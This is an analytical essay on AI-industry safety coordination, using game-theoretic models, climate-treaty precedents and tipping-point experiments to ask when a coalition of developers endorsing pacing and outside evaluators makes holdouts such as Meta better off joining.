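# How large a coalition of AI developers must be before its safety norms bind those who refuse them

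## What it takes for a norm to bind a developer that refuses it

Companies that build advanced AI sometimes adopt safety norms that no law requires, on how to test a model, whom to let inspect it, when to release it and how fast to build the next one. Other companies decline. The question is how large or how well placed the first group must be before the others do worse by declining than by joining. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, on a single Saturday in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, SpaceXAI and OpenAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace for their models. Within days, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had declined to join them, according to *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026).

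### The terms

A *coalition* is the set of developers that have accepted a given safety norm, either by signing something or in practice. A *holdout* is a developer within the norm's intended scope that does not follow it. Both terms apply to one norm at a time, so a company can belong to one coalition but not another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, started the September exchange with an essay that proposed, among other things, giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic immediately committed to this and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), so the coalition on evaluators had two members. Four leaders had agreed to some form of *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up,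 but Berkowitz noted that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

A norm *binds* a holdout when the holdout is better off following it than refusing, whether or not any law requires it. In this sense, a norm can bind a developer that still denounces it, but it does not bind one that follows it out of conviction, to its own disadvantage. *Free riding* is benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. A *lever* is a means of making refusal worse for a holdout, such as denying it computing power, contracts, insurance or staff.

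The *depth* of a norm is how much it requires beyond what its followers would have done anyway. Depth is easy to overlook because a shallow norm gains members quickly and looks successful. Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make sure it was safe. If so, a norm of delaying release until a company has finished its own safety checks would have required nothing new of Meta, and outsiders would have learned very little from Meta's signature. A "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves would be much deeper, and Amodei put it among the hardest things for governments to agree on.

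### Persuasion, private cost and law

Sometimes a holdout changes its mind. SpaceXAI may have done so. Elon Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but an hour after Amodei's essay appeared he wrote "Dario is right." Nobody is known to have made the consequences of refusing worse in that hour. Persuasion takes little effort, but it wears off, and it doesn't bind a developer that has heard the argument and disagrees. Zuckerberg answered that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace by itself, partly because it would be liable for harm.

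Private pressure can make a developer follow a norm it still thinks is foolish. Cloud companies can refuse to rent it chips, banks can refuse to buy its model, insurers can charge it more, and its engineers can leave.

A law backs the norm with state penalties and applies to every developer in the state's territory at once. The coalition's size then matters mostly because it affects whether legislators pass the rule. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Meta, took this route when they petitioned Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. But a national law does not reach developers outside the country.

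In practice the routes overlap. Liability is a matter of law, but a developer is likely to feel it through insurance premiums and cautious lawyers well before any court rules. Still, private cost is the route by which a coalition's size could bind a developer without a legislature, so the question of size is mostly about private cost.

### The holdout's choice

Take a developer deciding whether to follow a norm that others already follow. Let *C* be the cost of complying: slower releases, staff time, lost sales. Let *F* be the gain from free riding, for instance the customers it would win from rivals that have slowed down. Let *P* be the penalty that various levers impose on a refuser. There is also a benefit *B*, a safer world, which the developer enjoys either way because the others are showing restraint. If it complies it ends up with *B* − *C*. If it refuses it gets *B* + *F* − *P*. It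 complies when the first is at least as large as the second, and since *B* appears on both sides it drops out:

*P* − *F* ≥ *C*

In words, the penalty for refusing, minus the gain from free riding, has to be at least the cost of complying. The disappearance of *B* is the awkward part. However much a developer values the safety that others provide, that safety gives it no reason to join. (This is slightly too harsh for a very large developer, whose own compliance makes the world noticeably safer; it can subtract that benefit from *C*.)

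Suppose complying costs a company $10 billion a year and free riding would bring in $6 billion. The condition then requires a penalty of at least $16 billion, the sum of the two. A $12 billion penalty would exceed the cost of compliance, but the company would still refuse.

The penalty for refusing probably grows as the coalition grows. If one cloud company in ten turns a holdout away, the holdout can rent from another, but if nine do, the tenth can charge far more. A developer that refuses alone also draws more public attention than one of many. The cost of complying may even fall, as members share auditors and testing tools. Through these effects, each developer that joins gives the remaining holdouts more reason to join.

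But the gain from free riding also grows with the coalition. If one of five rivals slows down, the customers, researchers and investors it loses are split among the other four, but if four slow down, the fifth gets nearly all of them. The last holdout therefore faces both the heaviest penalty and the strongest temptation to refuse. Adding a member makes refusal less attractive only if the penalty grows faster than the gain, and there seems to be no general rule for when it does, because that varies with the norm and the means of pressure.

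Axios called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody defected. In the terms above, *P* − *F* stays below *C* at every coalition size. The evidence offered for this was the petitioners' own statement that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". That statement covers only a lab acting alone, so it fits equally well with a game in which each developer would slow down if enough others did. The two games give a developer different incentives only once most of its rivals have joined. Meta was near that position in September and refused, which is some evidence for a prisoner's dilemma, though not much, because the endorsers had committed themselves to little and nobody had attached a penalty to refusing.

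One refusal damages some norms more than others. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, described Meta as the "weakest link" because a slowdown is only as effective as the company least willing to slow, even if all the others agree to it. This seems about right for pacing, though the effect is delayed. Rivals need to speed up again only as the holdout uses up their lead, and a holdout that starts well behind needs time to do that. Amodei made the same point about China, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. The weakest-link argument mostly fails for resident evaluators, because an inspector at Anthropic can reduce the risk from Anthropic's models whatever Meta does, and Meta wins few customers by keeping inspectors out.

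### Large by which measure

The table below lists the main developers in late 2026. Capability scores come from an index that the firm Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles by testing models. They date from 27 October, except Meta's, which is from two weeks later and comes from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Compute means the AI chips that each developer uses for research, training and running its models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates it as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power (H100e) and gives 90% ranges. Revenue is a recent rate extended to a full year. Anthropic's figure is for the end of July and comes from Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). OpenAI's is for the end of November and comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s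 Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

| Developer | On a slower pace, September 2026 | Model (index score) | Compute in use, December 2025, millions of H100e | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | Endorsed | GPT-6 Astra (57) | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | $50 billion |
| Google DeepMind | Endorsed | Gemini 4 Argon (50) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | No separate figure |
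| SpaceXAI | Endorsed | Grok 4.6 (no current score) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | No separate figure |
| Meta | Declined | Muse Wonder (44) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | No separate figure |
| Moonshot (China) | No endorsement | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | No estimate | No figure |
| DeepSeek (China) | No endorsement | V4.1 Flash (32) | No estimate | No figure |
| Z.ai (China) | No endorsement | GLM-5.3 (32) | No estimate | No figure |
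| Alibaba (China) | No endorsement | Qwen4-Max (no current score) | No estimate | No figure |

Some of the gaps matter. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 came close to the top on an older version of the index in August, but that score does not convert to the new scale. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only the largest American developers so far. The top of the list also changes within weeks. By late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on their own test in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026).

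The endorsers of pacing were four of the five big American developers, or four of nine if Chinese developers are included. They had all the leading models: Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the October index, and Meta's best model was 14 points behind the leader. But a company can lag on hard scientific and coding tasks and still rank near the top with the public. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reported the standings for 16 to 22 November on Arena, where people vote between models without knowing which is which. Google held the first three places, Meta came fourth and Anthropic's best model came seventh.

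The endorsers' share of compute depends on which chips are counted. Of the chips that the five American labs used, the endorsers had about 84% and Meta 16% on the median estimates, though Meta's share could be anywhere from about 11% to 24% given the uncertainty in its own figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's working stock at very roughly 16 million H100e at the end of 2025, and the endorsers had about a third of that.

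The shares also change when compute is counted by owner, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth. Epoch AI calculated that those two, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71%. That leaves roughly 35% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, probably more than all four endorsers combined, and none of the three was among Saturday's endorsers. It is also unclear whether an endorsement from DeepMind's chair indicates what Google's cloud business would do. Chinese developers make up nearly half the list of firms, but by the count in Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, only about 10% of the compute delivered since 2022 has gone to China, against 72% to the United States.

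All these compute figures are a year old, and the ranking may have changed. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. The company has also agreed to rent an entire SpaceX data center of about 300,000 H100e, half of what SpaceXAI was using the previous December.

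Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all their income from AI, while Meta began offering its Muse assistant only in September and has barely started to charge for it. Meta's small AI income may protect it more than it weakens it, because disapproving customers have little to take away. Forlini reported that Meta planned $145 billion of capital spending on compute in 2026, which it can pay for out of advertising.

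The right way to measure a coalition's size depends on how it puts pressure on the holdout. If it threatens to withhold chips, who owns the chips matters. If it threatens to take business elsewhere, the threat depends on which customers support it and how much the holdout earns from them. If it tries to embarrass the holdout, people may notice only the number of firms on each side. The holdout's own capability affects how much it gains by refusing, because a developer close to the frontier gains more, and sooner, when its rivals slow down.

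### Precedents and positions

Three older cases offer evidence from outside AI. Responsible Care is a safety code that chemical makers adopted in the years after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. As in AI, one company's accident damages the reputation of all, but the chemical makers sold established products and were not racing to build more powerful ones. The payment card security standard, which the big card networks wrote for every shop that handles card data, is a private rule with real penalties. However, the networks do not compete with the shops, whereas AI developers would be binding their own rivals. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, countries faced the same temptation to profit from others' restraint. But the treaty's members were states that could restrict trade with outsiders, and industry expected to have substitutes.

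Views on how a coalition could bind holdouts tend to fall into four groups. Some people think a critical mass is enough, because past a certain size each remaining developer does better by joining. Others expect voluntary coalitions to stay small, or to grow only by requiring little, because a developer gains most from free riding when many others are restraining themselves. A third group thinks size matters less than control of something the refuser cannot do without, such as chips or access to customers. A fourth thinks leading developers should not have the power to bind their rivals, however good the norm, because they could use the same power to shut out competition.

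## The view that a critical mass is enough

If a critical mass is enough, a coalition that reaches it keeps growing without needing a law or control of the chip supply. This would explain why a norm can look hopeless for years and then spread in months. Developers can start following the norm because enough others do, without changing their minds about the norm itself.

### Critical groups and thresholds

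*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) starts with professional ice hockey players who didn't wear helmets. Some thought a helmet would slow them down, and others feared ridicule. One player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He thought nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Another player, Don Awrey, saw a colleague's head injury and announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but he did not do so.

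Schelling compared how well a participant does by restraint and by refusal as the number of others who restrain themselves rises. In a prisoner's dilemma, refusal is better for the participant at every number. Even there, he identified a critical group size, *k*, the smallest coalition whose members do better by restraining themselves together than if nobody did. But *k* is not a tipping point, because outsiders do better still and have no reason to join. A tipping point exists only if restraint is worse for a participant than refusal when few practise it and better when many do. Then a group can get stuck with everybody refusing, even though universal compliance would also last once people expected it.

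How many members are needed depends on the norm. Schelling pointed out that if enough whalers hunt without limit, those who hold back won't gain from their restraint, however many of them there are, so the outcome depends on how many stay out. If shipowners want a lighthouse, a big enough group can split the cost and gain more than they spend, however many others use the light for free. Staying out of a whaling quota becomes more tempting as others join, because an unrestrained whaler catches more when others hold back. Staying out of the lighthouse group becomes less tempting, because each owner who pays makes a share cheaper. Among AI norms, pacing looks like the whaling quota, and resident evaluators look more like the lighthouse.

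The existence of a rule can also change how people see those who follow it. Schelling noted that wearing a helmet voluntarily may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet that the league requires. Similarly, investors may think a developer has fallen behind if it delays a model alone, but probably not if it delays along with seven rivals.

Schelling assumed that all players were alike. The sociologist Mark Granovetter dropped that assumption in 1978 and gave each person a *threshold*, the share of others who must act before that person does. If *x* is the share of people acting now, and *T*(*x*) is the share whose thresholds are below *x*, then *T*(*x*) will act next. *Modelling social norms* states the general result that the group settles at a point where *T*(*x*) = *x*, of which there can be several.

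A small change in one developer's threshold for adopting a norm can determine whether the rest of the industry adopts it. Suppose the first of ten developers will adopt the norm unprompted, the second will once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on. All ten eventually adopt it. But if the second developer waits for two others instead of one, only the first adopts it. These two industries would look almost identical in a survey. A coalition's present size is therefore poor evidence of how close it is to tipping.

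Economists have also asked which members to recruit. In *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) studied situations in which each party's risk depends on the others' precautions as well as its own. They worked out when a group stuck with too little precaution can tip to a better outcome, and described the *minimum critical coalition*, the smallest group whose switch leads everyone else to switch. They later extended this in *Social Reinforcement* to other cases in which one person's action makes the same action more attractive to others. On their account, a campaigner needs to persuade only the right few firms in an industry.

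### Ten equal developers

Suppose an industry has ten equal developers and a safety norm costs each of them 10, in whatever unit of money. Each developer that complies imposes a penalty of 2 on anyone who refuses, perhaps by steering shared customers away. It also hands the refuser 0.5 in business that it gives up by complying. With *m* others complying, a refuser suffers a penalty of 2*m* and gains 0.5*m* from free riding. The condition for complying, *P* − *F* ≥ *C*, becomes:

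1.5*m* ≥ 10

Six other complying developers produce only 9, but seven produce 10.5, so a developer complies once seven others do. The table compares what members and outsiders face at each coalition size. Complying is the better choice whenever the figure is at least 10.

| Coalition size | Net penalty if a member leaves | Net penalty if an outsider stays out | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | Members leave |
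| 6 | 7.5 | 9.0 | Members leave |
| 7 | 9.0 | 10.5 | Depends on who moves first |
| 8 | 10.5 | 12.0 | Outsiders join |
| 9 | 12.0 | 13.5 | The last outsider joins |
| 10 | 13.5 | None left | Everybody stays |

In a coalition of seven, each member has only six fellow members and would rather leave, while each outsider sees seven members and would rather join. A coalition of eight keeps its members and attracts the remaining two developers. A coalition of fewer than seven loses all its members. An outcome is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, which happens only when every developer is in the coalition or none is.

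Heal and Kunreuther's minimum critical coalition has seven members here, provided something keeps the seven in place while the eighth decides. Each of the seven loses only 1, so someone could hold the group together by covering their combined loss of 7. A developer that moves first and alone loses the full 10, so developers lose much less by moving together than by moving one at a time.

Once everybody has joined, the coalition can survive worse conditions than it needed to get started. The penalty each member imposes could fall from 2 to about 1.6 before anyone left. This kind of lag, called hysteresis, also appears in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s threshold model for social tipping*.

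If *p* is the penalty per complying member and *f* is the free-riding gain per member, the number of others required is:

*m* ≥ *C* / (*p* − *f*)

As *f* approaches *p*, the required number grows without limit. If *f* equals *p*, no coalition is large enough, and if *f* is greater, each new member makes refusing more attractive. In an industry of ten, a coalition of all nine of a holdout's rivals can fail even while *f* is below *p*. With *f* at 0.9, the nine produce a net penalty of only 9.9, and the holdout still refuses.

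The even steps in this example also make the critical-mass view look stronger than it is, because they leave out the extra temptation that the last holdout faces. Suppose each complying developer gives up business worth 1.5, which the refusers split equally. Seven others are still enough to make an eighth developer comply, and the ninth follows (just barely). But the tenth would gain 13.5 by refusing and suffer a penalty of 18, so its net penalty would be 4.5, less than the compliance cost of 10. It stays out while the other nine stay in, so a coalition can pass critical mass and still fail to bind the last developer.

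The number of firms needed changes again when firms are unequal. Schelling suggested treating a player that influences others twice as much, and feels their influence twice as much, as a coalition of two. If three of the ten developers in the even-steps example merge into one giant, eight firms remain. The giant's compliance cost is 30, and each small rival that complies imposes a net penalty of 4.5 on it, so it complies only when all seven do. The small firms can't reach that point alone, because each faces a penalty of at most 9 from its six small rivals, which is less than its compliance cost. The giant therefore has a veto. If it joins out of conviction and stays, only five small firms need to join it before the other two follow. Once all seven comply, the giant is better off complying even if its convictions fade.

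With these numbers, no coalition can bind a developer that makes up more than a third of the industry, because its rivals are too small to penalize it enough. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the largest user of AI chips among the five big American developers, had about 28% of their total at the end of 2025.

### Getting past the unstable middle

As a coalition grows from one member to seven, each developer would comply if enough others did, but loses money until then. A *minimum participation clause*, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, can prevent these losses by having the agreement take effect only once a stated number or share has joined.

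If the ten developers set the clause so that obligations start only when eight have signed, a developer loses nothing by signing early, because no one has to comply if only five sign. When the eighth signs, the obligations start for all eight at once, and each then prefers complying to leaving. The clause doesn't make compliance less burdensome, but it removes the risk of having to comply as one of only five.

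The clause has to set the right number, though. A clause set at six would start an agreement that its members want to leave, and one set at ten would let any one developer block the norm by refusing to sign. In the version with a giant, a clause that counted firms could take effect with seven small firms and no giant, and the agreement would then collapse. The clause would have to count shares of the industry or name the giant. No clause helps if the gain from free-riding reaches the penalty, because no coalition size is then safe.

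Joining isn't the same as obeying, either. A 2026 model of agreements among frontier AI developers, which an amateur modeler posted online with illustrative numbers, treats the two decisions separately. Membership is worth more as the agreement covers more of the world's frontier AI capacity, rising from nothing at no coverage to 0.80 at full coverage. Following the rules costs 0.20. Inspectors catch half the cheaters, and they also wrongly punish 6% of honest members. The fine is 1.46. Joining honestly then beats staying out once coverage exceeds:

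(0.20 + 0.06 × 1.46) / 0.80 ≈ 0.36

That is, membership starts to pay when the agreement covers 36% of frontier capacity, counting only capacity that inspectors can credibly verify.

The fine must also fall within a range. At 60% coverage, a fine below about 1.02 leaves secret cheating worthwhile, and one above about 4.67 drives away honest developers, who fear being punished by mistake. The range narrows as coverage falls. On the same numbers, it disappears below about 33%, where any fine large enough to stop cheating also makes joining not worthwhile. Better detection lowers the fine needed to deter cheating without driving developers away, so it may be the most useful part of the design.

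The 36% threshold depends on the model's inputs, especially the payoff for a developer that stays outside. The model sets that payoff to zero at every level of coverage, so free riding never becomes more tempting as coverage grows. If the payoff instead rose in proportion to coverage, reaching 0.40 at full coverage, the threshold would double to about 72%. If it reached 0.80, there would be no threshold, for the same reason as in the ten-developer example.

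### Tariffs on outsiders

The most detailed case for binding outsiders comes from climate policy. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes that member countries agree on a minimum domestic price for carbon dioxide emissions and charge a flat tariff on all imports from nonmembers. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods, because its main purpose is to get countries to join.

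Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and simulated 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0% to 10%. For each version he searched for a coalition that no group of regions would want to change by joining or leaving.

| Carbon price per ton | Result |
|---|---|
| Any price, no tariff | No region joined |
| $12.50 or $25 | Full participation with tariffs of about 2% or more |
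| $50 | Over 90% of the possible gains with tariffs of 5% or more |
| $100 | Some regions stayed out even at 10% |

The failure at $100 shows that a club can shrink when it demands more of its members. A tariff does the same harm to a nonmember at any carbon price, but the cost of complying rises steeply with that price. Most countries preferred to pay the tariff, and since few had joined, few were charging it. At medium tariffs, the average world carbon price was lower when the club demanded $100 than when it demanded $50. Similarly, an AI coalition that demands very strict norms could end up with less safety than one that demands moderate ones.

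In Nordhaus' worked example, the United States decides whether to join a club of all the other high-income countries with a carbon price of $25 a ton. Without a tariff, it is better off staying out by $8.2 billion a year, but with a 4% tariff, it is better off joining by $44.1 billion. Of this $52.3 billion change, only $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the harm of being an outsider. The other $36.7 billion comes from charging tariffs to countries that are still outside.

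Penalizing outsiders is profitable in Nordhaus' model, which matters for the comparison with AI. He estimates that a 2% tariff would benefit the United States by $23 billion a year even if it were the club's only member. Such a club hardly needs a critical mass. The estimate depends partly on his assumption that nonmembers don't retaliate, which he thought would require changes to trade law, and he warned about the danger to the trading system. AI developers have no equivalent of a tariff. A cloud company that turns a holdout away loses the revenue, and a developer that boycotts a supplier has to find another one. If penalizing holdouts costs the members money, each of them will be tempted to leave it to the others.

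Nordhaus drew on the economist Scott Barrett, who reviewed environmental treaties and found very few that got countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway. Those that succeeded used *external* penalties, which are imposed through some other relationship, such as trade. With an internal penalty, members punish a holdout by giving up their own restraint, as if the September endorsers threatened to race again unless Meta slowed down. Carrying out that threat would hurt the endorsers and everybody else along with Meta, so Meta would have good reason to doubt that they would do it.

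*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that even with external penalties, tying trade to a public good at best creates two stable outcomes, and players can't rely on reaching the better one. In the paper's laboratory tests, linking the two sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, depending on how much players stood to gain from trade compared with the public good.

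Members need not all do the same thing. In an extension of Nordhaus' club, Iverson (2024) let countries in a second tier avoid tariffs by pricing carbon at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average. Only the United States and the European Union remained in the stable first tier, but worldwide emission cuts were four and a half times what they would be without coordination, though still only a third of the efficient level. In the AI version, a few leaders would accept a strict norm and a larger group would accept a weaker one.

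### What happened in the laboratory

Much of the talk about a 25% tipping point goes back to one experiment. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members paired off at random and each typed a name for a face in a picture. A pair earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

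They ran the groups in pairs, one with confederates making up less than 25% and the other with 25% or more. The old name survived in all five groups with the smaller minority, where on average only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new one at the end. Most participants switched in all five groups with the larger minority. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

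The result may not apply to AI developers, because nobody in the game cared which name won. A participant who switched gave up nothing as long as the next partner had switched too. A developer that adopts a costly norm continues to bear the cost after everyone else has adopted it, and may earn more by being different. Centola and colleagues said that 25% is not a universal figure. When Meta declined, the September endorsers of pacing were already four of nine leading developers, well over a quarter.

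*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) came closer to a hard case, because the first participants to abandon the norm paid the most. The experiment divided 1,020 people into 54 small societies, whose members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first blue paid everyone more, and it became the norm. Then preferences gradually shifted until green was better for everyone. But a mismatched pair paid a penalty, and the penalty was larger for whoever had chosen the less popular color.

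If *b* is the extra reward for choosing green and *p* is the maximum penalty, the share of switchers at which even somebody with no hope of influencing others should follow is:

0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*

The researchers varied the two amounts and watched which societies changed. With a tipping point of 43%, none of the six societies changed, although everybody would have been better off if they had. At 30% all six changed, and at 23% five of six did. The chance of change dropped sharply once the tipping point passed 35%. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and only one society in six abandoned blue. Penalties in general protect whatever most people are doing at the time. In AI today that is mostly racing, and investors may punish a developer for slowing long before anyone punishes it for refusing to slow.

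The formula also gives a rough answer to the objection that safety norms burden those who follow them. In the experiment *b* was positive, since green paid more by the end, so the tipping point was always below half. For a norm that is a net burden to its followers, *b* is negative. If the burden is 40% of the maximum penalty, the formula puts the tipping point at 70%, and if the burden equals the penalty, at 100%. Andreoni and colleagues didn't test such cases, and the arithmetic may not carry over exactly, but the result is consistent with the ten-developer example. Tipping plausibly happens with burdensome safety norms too, but the 25% figure doesn't apply to them, and the true number is probably well over half.

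Andreoni and colleagues also found ways to help societies reach the 43% tipping point, which had been too high for them to reach unaided. When members were polled on which color they preferred, five of six societies changed. Telling members what people in other societies preferred worked in four of six. Paying the first movers worked in only three, because it did nothing for the people who had to move second. Faster feedback about others' choices worked in only one, apparently because would-be leaders quickly saw that nobody was following. A minimum participation clause works somewhat like the poll, because it lets each developer learn how many others are willing to join before it has to spend anything.

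The experiment that most resembles the AI problem is by Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, because contributing in it really was costly. Students in groups of five voted on which of two games to play, played it for five rounds, and voted again, four times in all. One game was a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone shared the benefit of each contribution, whether they had contributed or not. In the other, only contributors benefited, so contributing paid once enough others did it. The number of others needed was:

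(*c* + *d* − *b*) / (*b* − *α*)

*c* is the cost of contributing, *b* is what a contributor receives per contribution, *α* is what a refuser receives per contribution, and *d* is an extra cost that comes with the tipping game. In the harder version, *c* was 5, *b* was 2, *α* was 0 and *d* was 2. This puts the tipping point at 2.5, so a player did better by contributing once three of the other four had. If *α* rises to equal *b*, there is no tipping point, as with the ten developers when *f* reaches *p*.

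Every group that chose the tipping game reached full contribution. In the harder version of the experiment, contributions in the prisoner's dilemma began at 62% and fell to 5% by the last round. When full cooperation paid 10 in both games, all twenty groups were playing the tipping game by the second vote. But when the tipping game could pay at most 8, all twenty began with the prisoner's dilemma, which still offered 10 in principle, and ten never left it. Groups that had cooperated fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma were the least likely to leave, and they probably earned less as a result.

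For AI, the hard part is *α*. The experimenters could deny refusers the benefit, but a coalition can't exclude them from a safer world. It would have to offer members a benefit it can withhold from others, such as shared testing tools or access to certain customers, and that benefit would have to be worth more than the business a holdout gains. The students' votes suggest that developers might resist such a norm if it looked clumsier or more expensive than a voluntary one, even after the voluntary one had begun to fail.

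## The view that voluntary coalitions stay small or weak

In the ten-developer example, every member of the coalition could hurt refusers. Economists who study environmental treaties usually begin by assuming that members can't. They ask how many parties would hold back if their only reward were that others did too, and if no court could make anybody join, and they usually find that very few would. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found in two models that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. Carraro and Siniscalco, in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, found that coalitions do form, but only a small number of countries join them.

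### Three firms out of ten

Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, called a coalition *profitable* if every member does better than it would if nobody cooperated. A profitable coalition can still be unstable, even if it includes everybody and its members gain a lot.

Suppose an industry has ten identical firms, and nobody penalizes those that refuse to restrain themselves. Each firm that does restrain itself gives up 10 and provides every firm, itself included, with a benefit of 4. A firm acting alone gives up 10 to get 4. If two firms act, each gets 8, which is still too little. If three act, each gets 12 and comes out ahead by 2.

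If one of the three left, it would save its 10, but the other two would each be paying 10 for a benefit of 8. They would stop paying, and the leaver would get nothing instead of 2. A fourth firm gets 12 without paying. If it joined, it would get 16 and pay 10, leaving it with 6, so it stays out, as do the other six firms.

The coalition of three is stable but binds nobody. Its members restrain themselves because each is indispensable to the other two, while the seven outsiders carry on as before and each earn six times as much as a member. The ten firms gain 90 in total, compared with the 300 they would gain if all of them restrained themselves.

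Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved that in problems of this kind the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 10/4, or 2.5, so the coalition has three members, and would still have three in an industry of a hundred firms. The next table varies the benefit while keeping the cost at 10 and the industry at ten firms.

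| Benefit to every firm from one firm's restraint | Firms that restrain themselves | Total gain | Total gain if all ten did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2.1 | 5 | 55 | 110 |
| 4 | 3 | 90 | 300 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |
| 11 | 10, even without an agreement | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the first four rows, the coalition shrinks as the stakes rise. Barrett concluded that countries cooperate least where cooperation would do the most good. In the last row, each firm's own benefit exceeds its cost, so it would hold back even if nobody else did, and no coalition is needed. The table includes only benefits to the firms themselves, so a norm could be worth a great deal to the public and still give developers little reason to follow it.

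Carraro and Siniscalco pointed out that choosing whether to join is a game of chicken. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, refusing is better only if enough others join, and every firm would like to be among the seven. This gives firms a reason to rule themselves out early. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) describes models in which countries decide in turn, and the first to move commit themselves to doing little, which puts pressure on the rest. Meta's quick refusal in September would be equally consistent with this pattern and with simple disagreement.

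### What the others do when one leaves

The result depends heavily on how the remaining members react when a firm leaves. Suppose all ten firms are in the coalition, each earning 30, and they have agreed that if one leaves, the others will stop cooperating. A firm that believed this would stay, because it would lose everything by leaving. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens 1997) contrasts this "grand stable coalition" thesis with the "small stable coalitions" thesis of Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco.

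Like other internal penalties, this one is hard to believe. If one firm left, the nine others would earn 26 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping, so they would probably carry on and the leaver would get 36. Finus also objected that a theory with such a strong punishment does little to explain why countries have so much trouble cooperating.

Repeated interaction doesn't solve the problem. According to well-known results, patient players who keep meeting can sustain cooperation in a group of any size by threatening to punish cheats. Barrett objected that people who can negotiate an agreement can also renegotiate it. He considered a fairly mild punishment, in which the cheat restrains itself for one period while the others don't. With the numbers above, each punisher gets 4 in that period. If they forgave the cheat and everyone restrained themselves, each would get 2 in a group of three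 but 6 in a group of four. Three firms would therefore carry out the punishment, but four would forgive the cheat, so the limit is again three.

AI developers have an advantage over countries because, as Barrett noted, firms that are legally allowed to cooperate can sign a contract and enforce it in court. When the law forbids cooperation, they may not even be able to negotiate openly. But a contract binds only the firms that sign it. Barrett found the same small coalitions even when he assumed that every signatory would keep its word, because the hard part is persuading the fourth firm to sign.

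The three members could also pay the fourth firm to join. It gives up 6 by joining, and its restraint is worth 4 to each member, or 12 altogether. If each member pays it slightly more than 2, it joins, and they end up with almost 4 each instead of 2. But each of the three would then do better to leave and collect 12 from the restraint of the firms that remain. Carraro and Siniscalco found that such payments enlarge a coalition only if the payers have committed to staying.

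### Broad agreements that ask little

Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, observed that free riding can continue even in a treaty that every country has joined, because every member does too little. The more an agreement demands, the more a country gains by staying out, and the bigger the punishment needed to deter it. Bigger punishments usually hurt the punishers more too, so they are less credible. Negotiators therefore choose between a "narrow but deep" treaty and a "broad but shallow" one.

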